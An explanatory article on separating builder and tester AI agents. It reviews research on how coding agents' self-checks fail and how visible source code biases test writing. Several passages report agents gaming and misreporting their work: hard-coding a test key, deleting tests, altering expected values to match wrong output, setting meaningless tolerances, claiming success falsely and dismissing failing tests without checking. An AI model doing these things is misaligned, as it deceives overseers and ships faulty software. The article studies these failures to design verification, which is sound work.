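# Separate builder and tester agents: testing a delivered artefact without seeing its source

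## Builders, testers, fixers and the evidence that software works

In a builder–tester pipeline, one AI agent, the builder, writes a program, and a separate agent, the tester, tests the finished product against the written requirements without reading the source code. The finished product is called the artefact and may be a running web application, a compiled module, a service or a file. When the tester finds a failure, a fixer diagnoses it and changes the source. The fixer may be the builder or a third agent. The literature also calls the builder a coder, generator or programmer, and the tester a verifier, evaluator or validator.

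Interest in the arrangement has grown because agents now write more code than people can read. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that Claude both writes and reviews about 90% of the code on the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Osmani also says that a person who has to check everything can run one or two agents at a time, but can run dozens or hundreds if the agents have a way to check their output. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the claim about how many agents a person can run is an assertion, not a measurement. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, conclude that line-by-line review cannot keep pace and that human control has to move from the code to the evidence about the code. The origin of that evidence then matters, because if the builder also wrote the tests, passing results may repeat the builder's own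 misreadings and omissions.

### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) defines a coding agent as a system that combines a model with tools for acting on its environment and uses the resulting observations to guide what it does next. The agent can write a file, run it, read the error message and edit the file.

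The harness is the ordinary software around the model that makes this possible. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines it as the loop that repeatedly prompts the model, handles its tool calls and determines when the run ends. Some definitions are wider. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), for example, also includes supplying context to the model and keeping state between steps.

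A harness also enforces rules. Hamdi and colleagues built a minimal one, SimpleAgent, for programs that simulate the mechanics of structures and materials. The model can either run Python code or submit an answer, and SimpleAgent rejects a submission unless the model has run some code and the latest run ended without an error code. This is a weak check, because a program can finish without an error and still print the wrong number.

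When there are several agents, the harness controls what each one sees. Each agent has its own conversation, the running record of instructions, actions and results that the model reads before each step. Context separation means keeping the builder's reasoning, code and tests out of the tester's conversation. The builder and tester can be the same model, started twice with different instructions. They can communicate through files, as in a harness that Anthropic described in March 2026, where one agent writes a file and another reads it and replies in the same file or a new one.

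### What each role receives and returns

| Role | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The specification | The artefact |
| Tester | The specification and the artefact, without the source | A verdict and, for each failure, a counterexample |
| Fixer | The specification, the source and the counterexample | A changed artefact, which goes back to the tester |

The specification is the written statement of what the artefact must do. A counterexample is an input or sequence of actions that makes the artefact violate the specification.

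Hamdi and colleagues extended SimpleAgent into a pipeline that closely follows this pattern. Both agents receive the task specification. The builder may run its own code up to three times before it must publish a candidate. The tester receives the candidate as a compiled Python file, which it can run without having the source. It writes tests from the specification, runs them, and sends back written feedback with the names of the failing tests, but doesn't share the test files or full logs. The builder then revises the code, so it also serves as the fixer. Only the tester can approve the final submission.

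Other pipelines divide the repair work differently. The literature review *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (2024) describes some systems in which the programmer refines its own code and others in which a separate debugger does. Hamdi and colleagues let their tester explain suspected causes and suggest corrections, but Sion and April forbid this, arguing that a tester that repairs becomes a second builder and takes on the builder's incentives.

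### A payment that must not go through twice

Sion and April illustrate their framework with a payment service and the requirement that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction. This property is called idempotency, which means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Their example of a failure, below, is hypothetical but realistic, and the steps around it are easy to fill in.

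The requirement exists because networks lose replies. If a shop's website sends a payment request and gets no reply, it has no way to determine whether the money moved, so it sends the request again. The specification therefore requires the website to attach a key to each payment and reuse that key on a retry. The service must record one transaction per key, however many times the key arrives.

The builder writes the service and a test that makes one payment and checks that one transaction appears. The test passes, even though the code never reads the key.

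The tester receives the specification, the address of the running service and a description of the requests it accepts. Based on the specification's sentence about retries, the tester sends a payment, drops the connection before the reply arrives, sends the same payment again with the same key, then lists the transactions on the account. The list should contain one transaction, but it contains two. The tester reports this one-line counterexample (payment request, timeout, retry, two transactions) and the requirement it violates. The report does not locate the fault in the code, because the tester has never seen the code.

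The fixer, which has seen the source, finds that the service ignores the key. It adds a table of used keys so that a repeated key returns the stored result instead of creating a new charge. The tester then reruns its whole suite on the new version, including the tests that passed before, because a repair can break something else. Sion and April freeze the suite during this loop so that nobody can make a failure disappear by changing the test.

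Suppose the fixer stored the keys under the customer's login session instead of their account. The original sequence now passes, but a customer who has to log in again between the two attempts still pays twice. Sion and April planted this fault in a correct version of their own service, and the builder's tests missed it in all five runs. To catch it, someone has to think of testing what happens when the customer logs out and back in between the attempts.

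### Tests, oracles and specifications

A test consists of an input and an oracle, which is a way of judging the output. Sion and April write a test suite *T* as a finite collection of pairs (*x*, *o*), where *x* is a single input or a series of interactions and *o* is the oracle. A program *P* passes when every oracle in *T* accepts what *P* does. Correctness, written *P* ⊨ *S*, is a stronger condition because it requires the program to satisfy the specification *S* on every input, including those not in *T*.

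Even with perfect oracles, every correct program passes *T*, but so do many faulty ones. Linger and Trammell (1996), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering Reference Model*, describe all testing as sampling from an infinite population of possible executions, and say that no test process can cover more than a minute fraction of them.

Oracles are often far from perfect. The textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, excerpted in O'Reilly's *Software Testing Principles*, says testers should write down the correct output in advance, because otherwise they are likely to accept a plausible but wrong result. The table for the retry test shows how much the oracle matters, since the input is always the same (pay, lose the reply, retry with the same key) and only the oracle changes.

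| What the oracle requires | Service that charges twice | Service that charges once and repeats its first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Both requests that reach the service succeed | Passes | Passes |
| The account shows exactly one transaction | Fails | Passes |
| The service answers the retry with an error | Fails | Fails |
| The account shows two transactions | Passes | Fails |

Only the oracle that expects one transaction separates the good service from the bad one. Requiring success from both requests is too weak because it checks the service's replies and not the transactions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent told the customer. Requiring an error on the retry produces a false alarm because it rejects correct behaviour. The oracle that expects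 two transactions comes from misreading the requirement. If the builder misread it in the same way, the faulty service passes and both agents agree that it works. Keeping the source from the tester does not by itself prevent this shared error.

Besides a single expected value, an oracle can be a rule that holds for any input, such as idempotency. A tool can then generate thousands of cases and check them all. An oracle can also be another program. When a team replaces an old system, Osmani recommends sending the same inputs to both versions and treating any difference as a bug or a breaking change that needs fixing.

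A program can meet its specification and still not do what people wanted. Sion and April separate the specification *S* from the stakeholders' actual requirement *R* and from the assumptions *W* about the environment in which the program will run. A correct development needs both *P* ⊨ *S* and *S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R*, where the second condition means that the specification and the assumptions together guarantee the requirement. A tester working from *S* can check only the first condition. If the shop's mobile app breaks the assumption by creating a new key for every attempt, customers can pay twice even though the service meets its specification.

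### Black-box testing and code review

Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs. Linger and Trammell define a black box as a mapping from the current input and the history of earlier inputs to a response. In their example, pressing 5 on a pocket calculator displays 175 after Clear, 1, 7, but displays 5 after Clear, 1, 7, plus. History also matters in the payment service, because a retry is the same request with a different history. Black-box tests of anything with a memory therefore tend to be sequences of actions.

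Code review means reading the source and judging what it would do. A competent reviewer might notice within a minute that the service ignores the key. Unlike a black-box tester, the reviewer could also point to the line responsible, find faults that no test triggered, and spot code that works but that nobody will be able to maintain. White-box testing lies between review and black-box testing, because the tester runs the program but picks the tests after reading the code.

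A tester observes what the program does when it runs with its database, libraries and configuration, while a reviewer predicts its behaviour from the code. End-to-end tests follow a user's whole path, from sign-up to confirmation page, and make no use of the code's internal structure. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, considers them very hard to trick for that reason.

Counting faults in the code can also mislead. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) reported from IBM's records that removing more than 60% of a product's errors could reduce its failure rate by less than 3%, because most errors rarely surface in use. This favours tests that imitate ordinary use, but such tests may miss a rare fault with terrible consequences.

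### Where the idea comes from

The advice to separate builders from testers is much older than language models. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland (2015) quote the principle of Glenford Myers, an author of *The Art of Software Testing*, that programmers should avoid testing their own programs, just as writers should not proofread their own work. The notes add the fair objection that good writers revise their work before showing it to anyone. Few people would stop a builder from running its own tests. The dispute is over how much those tests should count in the decision to release the software.

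For critical systems, the advice became a formal discipline called independent verification and validation. Its main standard is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, first published as IEEE (1986) and most recently revised as IEEE (2025). According to the definitions reproduced in NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), verification provides evidence that a product conforms to its requirements, and validation provides evidence that it solves the right problem and meets users' needs. NASA's reviewers consider what the software should do, what it should not do, and how it responds under adverse conditions, which would include a lost reply.

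NASA's software engineering handbook divides independence in this tradition into technical, managerial and financial dimensions. NASA's procedure also has the independent team examine the design and the implementation, so independence does not require ignorance of the source. Sion and April adapt the three dimensions to agents: the tester does not share the builder's conversation or artefacts, the builder's control loop cannot start, configure or stop the tester, and the tester's objective does not depend on the builder's success.

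Cleanroom engineering, developed at IBM in the 1980s, comes closer to the modern pipeline. Developers checked their programs by mathematical argument and did not run them. Linger and Trammell describe an independent certification team that controlled all execution, including the first run. The team based its tests on the specification and a statistical model of how people would use the product. Mills and colleagues reported that more than 90% of defects were found before the first run, compared with a customary 60%. The developers' own checking therefore found most of the defects, and the separate team mainly measured how reliable the result was. Agent builders, by contrast, run their code constantly.

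*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early version with language models that is now of historical interest, used one agent to write a program and another to write tests from the requirements without seeing the code. Huang and colleagues separated the two jobs because tests written right after the code, in the same conversation, tend to inherit the code's mistakes. A plain script, which they called a third agent, ran the tests and returned error messages to the programming agent for repair. With GPT-4 the system solved 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, against 90.2% for the best earlier method. About one in ten of its tests for HumanEval was wrong. AgentCoder's test designer never ran the program, whereas the tester of Hamdi and colleagues can run the artefact, investigate odd behaviour and add tests as it learns.

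## How agents' checks of their own work fail

Coding agents almost always test their code before they submit it, but a passing result is weak evidence that the code is correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten recent models chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of real software projects, and graded every submission with held-out tests that the agents could not see. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the held-out tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on harder tasks, in which an agent extends one feature over several stages. The pass rate on held-out tests was 52.7% for stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, and 50.4% for all stages.

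Held-out tests can also be wrong, but their errors explain only some of the failures. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, a model that re-ran suspicious cases attributed about a sixth of the failures to the held-out tests. Wang and colleagues manually checked 60 stages in which the agent's tests passed but the held-out tests failed. In all 60, the specifications or the existing code supported the held-out test's expected result.

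### Three ways self-validation fails

In self-validation, the builder writes and runs the checks on its own work. Sion and April distinguish three ways this can go wrong, and the payment service provides an example of each.

A builder that works until the tests pass will stop at any program that passes them, even an incorrect one. Suppose a visible test sends the same payment twice with the key "retry-1". The builder could add a line that ignores the second request whenever the key is "retry-1". The test would pass, but customers could still pay twice. Sion and April measure this failure as an evaluation gap, which is the share of programs that pass the visible tests minus the share that pass hidden tests for the same specification. They also cite work in which agents memorised test inputs or deleted tests.

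An agent's check of its own work can fail without any cheating. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in a company's business software, where faulty code raised an error message but a bad business decision usually did not. The agent almost always reported success. In one case it invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in a fridge and wrote working code based on it.

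Code and tests can also rest on the same misreading of the specification, so that they agree with each other but are both wrong. Suppose the specification gives amounts in cents and the builder reads them as euros. For an amount of 500, the service charges 500 euros and the test expects 500 euros, so the test passes even though a customer who owes five euros pays a hundred times too much. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests written after faulty code caught 14% of faults, against 25% for tests written independently. An agent can also repair its code until it passes the agent's own tests without making it correct. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), where an agent refines its code against tests it generated itself, most failures were programs that passed the agent's tests but failed the held-out ones.

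Finally, the code can be right while the tests cover only what the builder thought of. Sion and April observed only this one of the three failures in their main experiment. Their builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote programs that passed the hidden tests in all 15 runs. It correctly tied payment keys to the customer's account every time but never tested that link, so its tests missed the planted login-session fault. The code works at release, but a later change could break the link without the builder's tests catching it.

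Sion and April suggest that a strong builder and precise specifications may have suppressed the other two failures, and results on the harder tasks in *FeatureArc* support this. Wang and colleagues isolated 239 stages that failed the held-out tests even though the agent's own tests passed and covered every acceptance criterion. None of these stages built on an earlier failure. In 54.4% of them the agent had used the wrong logic or misread the specification, which can make its tests expect the wrong result. In 24.3% it had missed a case or left part of the work undone.

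### What went wrong in 249 failed runs

Hamdi and colleagues examined such runs to find out what the agents had checked. Their 17 tasks called for finite element programs, most of which compute how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two harnesses, SimpleAgent and the open-source OpenHands, for a total of 1,020 runs. The submitted program was correct in 677 of them. Another 94 ended without a submission, nearly all because the agent had used up its token budget. The analysis covers all of the remaining 249, in which the agent submitted a program that failed the benchmark's comparison with a reference program.

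Hamdi and colleagues developed the categories by reading more than 20 failed runs, trying draft definitions on model judges and revising the definitions where the judges disagreed. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) then labelled every run independently. Each judge received the task, the record of the run, the submitted program, the reference program and the benchmark results. Judges could give a run several labels, but they did not label weaknesses that the agent had fixed before submitting.

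The judges chose identical sets of labels for 104 runs. The other 145 went to an adjudicator, GPT-6 Astra, which read the judges' reasons without seeing their names and was told to reassess the evidence instead of counting votes. Before adjudication, the judges' agreement ranged from 0.55 for ineffective assertions to 0.88 for changes after the last test, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Models assigned the final labels, so the shares are approximate.

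| Failure | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted shape |
| Generic consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 treated general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, as confirmation that its solver was correct |
| Checks sharing the code's error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both the code and the expected results |
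| Tests altered to fit the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong output |
| Changes after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited code that had passed, and a total that can only grow became negative |
| Ineffective assertions | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was checking |

Inadequate coverage means the agent never tried a relevant situation. With generic consistency checks, the agent judged the result by properties that many wrong programs also have. The two occurred together in 55.0% of the runs. The shares add up to 194% because a run can have more than one label.

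Hamdi and colleagues excluded successful runs from the analysis, so none of these numbers is a failure rate. The 73.1% does not measure how often agents test inadequately, or how often inadequate testing leads to a wrong program. Tests may have been just as thin in the successful runs.

Kimi K3 had to compute the stress in a metal bar that hardens as it stretches past its yield point, where permanent deformation begins. The program passed Kimi K3's own tests but failed four of five benchmark checks. Invented numbers can illustrate how misreading a parameter could cause such a failure. Suppose the bar has a stiffness *E* of 200,000 megapascals (MPa) and yields at a stress of 200 MPa, or a strain of 0.001. Its hardening modulus *H*, the rise in stress per unit of permanent strain, is 50,000 MPa.

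When the bar is stretched to a strain of 0.002, part of the strain beyond yield is elastic, so the stress rises with a slope of *EH*/(*E* + *H*) = 40,000 MPa and reaches 200 + 40,000 × 0.001 = 240 MPa. An agent that takes *H* as the slope against total strain gets 200 + 50,000 × 0.001 = 250 MPa. If it calculates the test's expected value from the same reading, the test compares 250 with 250 and passes. A test that keeps the bar below its yield point would also pass, because *H* has no effect there.

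Numerical tests usually accept a result if it is within some tolerance of the expected value. GPT-5.6 Luna chose a tolerance larger than the displacement it expected, so a program that always returned zero would pass. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the expected displacement is 0.02 mm and the tolerance is 0.1 mm. A program would also pass if it computed a displacement of 0.02 mm in the wrong direction, or one five times too large. A tolerance of 1% of the expected value would reject all three results. Luna's submitted program failed all six benchmark checks.

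Some tests show what a program does without checking whether it is correct. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which many agent-written tests mainly observed the program's behaviour and asserted little about it. Prompting the agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change the outcome.

### Which failures a separate tester could remedy

Separation can directly block two of the six failures, altered tests and late changes. A builder cannot rewrite a test it does not hold, and it cannot deliver an untested change if the tester runs the whole suite on the exact version being delivered. Fourteen of the 15 late changes occurred in SimpleAgent, whose check on the latest run did not establish that the agent was submitting the code it had run. The separate tester that Hamdi and colleagues later added closes this gap, but it may rewrite or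 remove its own tests, so it could still discard a valid one.

An agent can also ignore a failing test without altering it. Wang and colleagues counted 367 stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its changes or predated them, but it had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those. Some of these claims may have been correct, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the held-out tests. A tester that can block the release at least prevents the builder from deciding alone that a failure can be ignored.

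Inadequate coverage, generic checks and ineffective assertions are faults of test design. A second agent that only tests may design better tests, but it may also make the same mistakes, such as trying only the perfect cube. An agent that programs well does not necessarily write good tests. In the single-attempt trials of Hamdi and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs (87.1%), but on average only 49.9% of its tests both accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones.

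Errors shared by the code and its checks are the hardest to catch by adding a separate tester. A separate tester helps if the builder copied the mistake from its code into its tests, but not if unclear wording in the specification leads both agents to the same misreading, or if both learned the same wrong convention in training.

### Models judging and correcting their own work

Asking the builder's model whether its code is right would take less work than using a separate tester, but the model may miss its own mistakes or favour its own output. In 2023, the Self-Refine method had a model criticise its own answer and then revise it. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), research published in 2024 showed that self-correction suffers when the critic shares the author's blind spots. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes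 related research on self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. In 2024, researchers showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to a preference for it. Others traced the preference to familiarity, since models gave higher scores to text they found predictable.

Many newer models still favour their own work. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, without being told who wrote them. Three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong code but 37–52% of other models' wrong code. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Four of the ten models showed no clear preference. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that revealing who wrote each answer changed little. For questions about medical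 images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models' preference for their own answers was stronger on average when those answers were wrong.

Researchers disagree about how to measure self-preference, since a model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran four earlier experiments with a baseline for the quality of the judge. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models had no detectable preference for their own text over other models' text. The objection about answer quality applies less to the code-review result, because all the code compared was wrong. However, a model may find its own mistakes the hardest to see.

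The reviewers' main weakness was in telling wrong implementations from correct ones, rather than self-preference. Opus 5.5 did best at this, yet when given a wrong and a correct implementation by the same author, it judged both correctly in only 18.8% of pairs. The reviewers could read the source and run tests, but the cases were difficult because the authors had already submitted the wrong versions as finished.

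A fresh conversation helps somewhat. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate code patches and measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, but 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the reply that contained it and 0.92 when it did so in a later turn of the same conversation. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, and more reasoning did not reliably help. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that one review in a new session beat two rounds of review in the original session, although the language of the reviews also differed.

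The near-perfect 0.99 does not carry over to harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), fresh agents estimated whether patches written by the same model would work. The agents could read the code but not run tests, and they scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on the same scale.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
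| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the agents to look for bugs made their estimates more realistic. But it lowered GPT's confidence in good and bad patches almost equally, so it did not help GPT tell them apart. Self-preference cannot explain the optimism, because Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own and the estimates were too high in every pairing. Having a different model review the patches would therefore not have removed the optimism.

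An agent can appear to correct itself without noticing or fixing a wrong answer. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a model called Hy3 scored eight points higher on a set of mathematics problems after revising its answers, but the whole gain came from repairing the format of the answers, whose content did not change. Real gains depend on which errors remain after the first attempt. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), self-review helped GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex but not Claude Opus 4.7, probably because Claude had already checked more while writing. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a related finding by Li that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors because the errors that remain are deeper.

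Coding agents seem to have more difficulty noticing an error than repairing it. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents never noticed the earlier mistake in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. They did notice it in 50 stages, and repaired it in 34 of those. Cuadron and Gupta tested whether outside information helps by sending agents a single message that verification had failed, without saying where. Depending on the model, agents had repaired 8–30% of newly failing tests by the next request without the message, and 28–60% with it. Starting a new conversation on the same code without the message did not help.

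## Choosing what the tester may see

A tester needs the specification to know what counts as correct, and enough technical detail to run the artefact and send it inputs. One document can supply both. In *LLM-Based Test Generation*, a survey of 95 sources, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) note that source code helps a test writer import modules and construct objects, but can also supply the expected outputs. Copying an import statement is harmless, but a test that copies its expected output from the code only checks the code against itself.

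| Input | What it adds | Bias it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The expected behaviour | Ambiguities and mistakes in the requirements |
| Interface, such as function signatures or a list of requests | How to call the artefact | Wrong or missing details, which misdirect the tests |
| Running artefact | Real responses, screens and error messages | Current output recorded as correct output |
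| Compiled code | The program itself, to run as often as needed | The same as the running artefact, plus the builder's logic if the tester decompiles it |
| Source | Branches, special cases and error handling | The builder's mistakes and incidental choices, taken for requirements |
| Builder's tests | Working set-up code and a view of what the builder checked | The builder's expected results and blind spots |
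| Builder's explanation | Intentions, known limits and start-up instructions | Reassurance, or a narrower version of the goal |

Where an input comes from matters as well as its type. If one model describes faulty code and a second model writes tests from that description, the second model never sees the code, but Liang and colleagues still count the description as derived from the implementation. A specification reconstructed from the code can therefore repeat the code's faults.

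### How faulty source misleads a test writer

A test writer has to decide what the output should be for every input it tries. If it can see the source, the easiest way is to trace what the code does. This works for regression tests, which protect existing behaviour from later changes, but it cannot expose a fault that is already in the code.

A bug in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, shows how this happens. The method `StringUtils.equals` should compare the contents of two pieces of text, even if they have different Java types, such as `String` and `StringBuilder`. It should therefore return true for the string "abc" and a `StringBuilder` that contains "abc". The buggy version returns false because it uses the `String` type's own comparison, which returns true only if the other object is also a `String`. The fixed version compares the characters.

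Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, use this method to illustrate the problem. A model that received the buggy version wrote a test with the right input (one object of each type) but the wrong expected result. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives the assertions for the same example, `assertFalse` from the buggy code and `assertTrue` from the fixed code.

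| Test for "abc" and a `StringBuilder` containing "abc" | On the buggy version | On the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| `assertFalse`, written from the buggy code | Passes | Fails |
| `assertTrue`, written from the fixed code | Fails | Passes |

Zhao and colleagues call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy code and fails on the fix, and effective if it does the opposite. A misguided test is worse than no test, because it makes the buggy code look correct and will wrongly fail once somebody fixes the bug.

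Even correct source can lead a tester to write tests that are too strict. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that sorts a list. If two items have equal keys and the requirements don't fix their order, either order is acceptable. A tester that copies the order from the current code will reject an equally correct later version that uses the other order.

### Tests written before and after the code

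Konstantinou and colleagues measured how much the code biases the tests. They used short programming tasks from HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974) and BigCodeBench (1,140), whose tasks are harder and often need external libraries. Five models each wrote ten programs per task. The researchers selected programs that ran but gave wrong answers on at least one but no more than half of the benchmark's tests, then kept the one per task that failed the fewest. The remaining faults were therefore fairly hard to find.

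The models then wrote tests for these faulty programs. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one. The detection rate was 25% for tests written from the task description in a fresh conversation and about 14% for tests written after the code in the same conversation.

A separate comparison used fresh conversations throughout and varied only the input. Adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection for every model.

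| Model | Loss from adding the code to the description (percentage points) | Loss from testing after coding in the same conversation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The losses in the two columns are similar, so a fresh conversation gives little protection if the tester then receives the faulty code. The description also lost most of its value once the code was present. Adding it to the code improved results by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

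Step-by-step prompting did not help. Konstantinou and colleagues asked models to reason about the expected behaviour before writing tests, or to question and correct their tests afterwards. When the code was visible, fault detection with either method was 13.4 points lower than with the description alone. When models summarised the code first, it was 15.5 points lower. With the self-questioning method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but they caught fewer faults.

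The problem seems to lie in the expected results, not in the choice of inputs. The researchers also counted how often a test made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, even if the test's expected result was wrong. Tests written from the description often triggered the fewest such differences, yet they detected the most faults. Tests written with the code in view triggered the faults but often had the wrong expected result, as in the `StringUtils.equals` example. Line coverage was similar across most methods and did not explain the gap in detection.

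When the researchers removed details from the MBPP task descriptions or made their wording vague, tests written from those descriptions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original descriptions plus the code. But these were small, self-contained Python tasks, and a model can often guess what such a function should do, whereas something like a company's refund rules is harder to guess.

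The study mostly used small, cheap models, and even its best method missed three quarters of the faults. The absolute rates are a poor guide to how well a current model would test a whole application. The direction of the effect is better established, since it held for all five models and appeared again with real Java bugs.

### Replacing the source with a description

Zhao and colleagues used 318 methods from Defects4J, covering 233 real bugs in 17 projects. They evaluated 13 configurations of 11 models, running two of the models both with and without extended reasoning. Each configuration wrote tests from the buggy version of a method and, separately, from the fixed version. They then ran every test on both versions.

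With the buggy source, a configuration wrote on average 137.69 misguided and 104.15 effective tests, out of about 3,500. With the fixed source, it wrote 16.46 misguided and 304.08 effective tests. The comparison shows how many tests the buggy source spoils, though in practice a tester can't have the fixed source until the bug has been repaired. Most tests fell into neither group because buggy and correct code usually behave alike. About 94% of the tests that passed on the buggy version also passed on the fixed one.

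Using a more capable model did not reduce the risk of misguided tests. Configurations that wrote many effective tests from fixed source also tended to write many misguided tests from buggy source (a correlation of 0.90), since a model that traces code accurately will also trace a bug accurately.

The researchers checked this by measuring how probable a model finds each test. For a test *T* made up of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ (words or parts of words) and a piece of code *C*, the score is the average log probability per token:

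*S*(*T*, *C*) = (1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *C*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

DeepSeek-V3 scored tests that other companies' models had written, with scores closer to zero meaning a more probable test. With the buggy code in view, misguided tests averaged −1.21 and effective tests −1.30. With the fixed code the order reversed, with misguided tests at −1.31 and effective tests at −1.23, so the expected results that the model rated more probable changed with the code it was shown.

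Zhao and colleagues then tried to remove this influence. A model first reads the code and describes what the method under test is meant to do. A new request then asks for tests, with the description included but the method's code left out. The surrounding class, including its other methods, stays visible in every condition.

| What the test writer sees | Misguided tests | Effective tests | Methods whose bug the tests detect |
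|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 137.69 | 104.15 | 45.46 |
| Buggy code and description | 146.08 | 121.92 | 51.85 |
| Description only | 113.00 | 186.77 | 73.31 |
| Neither | 64.38 | 95.38 | 55.46 |
| Description written after a search for bugs | 87.38 | 230.23 | 87.15 |

Models detected bugs in more methods when they saw only the method's name and surrounding class than when they saw the buggy code. But without the code or a description, they wrote many useless tests. Only 57% of these tests passed on at least one of the two versions of the code, compared with 81% when the models saw the description.

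Adding the description beside the code helped little, because the model could still see the code, which describes the same method in more detail. Where the two differ, the model can still take its expected result from the code. This is consistent with the Konstantinou study, where a task description added 1.9 points. Telling the model to look for bugs did not solve the problem either. When models analysed the code for mistakes and wrote tests with the code still in view, effective tests rose to 137.77, but misguided tests rose to 174.31. The same analysis worked much better when the model used it to write a description and then wrote the tests without seeing the code.

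A description can still repeat the code's bug. The researchers read all 636 descriptions that two of the models wrote after searching for bugs. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 318, 48 preserved the bug and 198 described the correct behaviour. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus the numbers were 66 and 151. One method builds the HTML for a tooltip, and its buggy version inserts the text without escaping special characters. A simple description stated that the text passed in should already be escaped, which made escaping the caller's responsibility. The resulting tests included three misguided ones and no effective ones. A description written after a search for bugs stated that the method itself should escape the text, and it led to five effective tests.

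This method is useful for old code without a written specification. In a builder–tester pipeline, the specification is written before the code, so there is no need to reconstruct one from the builder's work.

### When the interface or the running artefact misleads

A tester that cannot read the source can still see traces of the implementation. *RESTestBench* (Kogler, Dornauer and colleagues, 2026) studied testers that never read code. The benchmark has three web services, 106 requirements, each in a precise and a vague version, and 228 deliberate faults that violate particular requirements. Some models wrote each test in one step from the requirement and the interface description. Others also sent requests to the running service and used the responses to refine the test.

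Tests were considerably less effective when the model explored a faulty service, especially if the requirements were vague. In some cases this cancelled the benefit of exploring. A vague requirement leaves the model to work out the expected result, and the obvious source is the service's response. With precise requirements, exploring was unnecessary.

A tester who can't see the source still has to run the artefact, so the textbook advice to write down the expected result in advance still applies. Later changes to a test need different treatment depending on what they change. Correcting a wrong web address or adding a missing login repairs the set-up, but replacing the expected value with the service's output can hide the violation the test was meant to find, as Liang and colleagues point out.

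Interface descriptions can be wrong without anyone noticing. *Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness* (2026) reports an experiment that put errors into OpenAPI files, which list a web service's requests and responses in machine-readable form. The errors worsened the results of all three testing tools on both systems. With one type of error, coverage stayed near normal while the quality of requests and responses fell sharply, so a team watching only coverage would have missed the problem. Kogler and colleagues corrected their own interface files by hand wherever the files didn't match the services. When the builder writes the interface file, such a mismatch may itself be a fault worth reporting.

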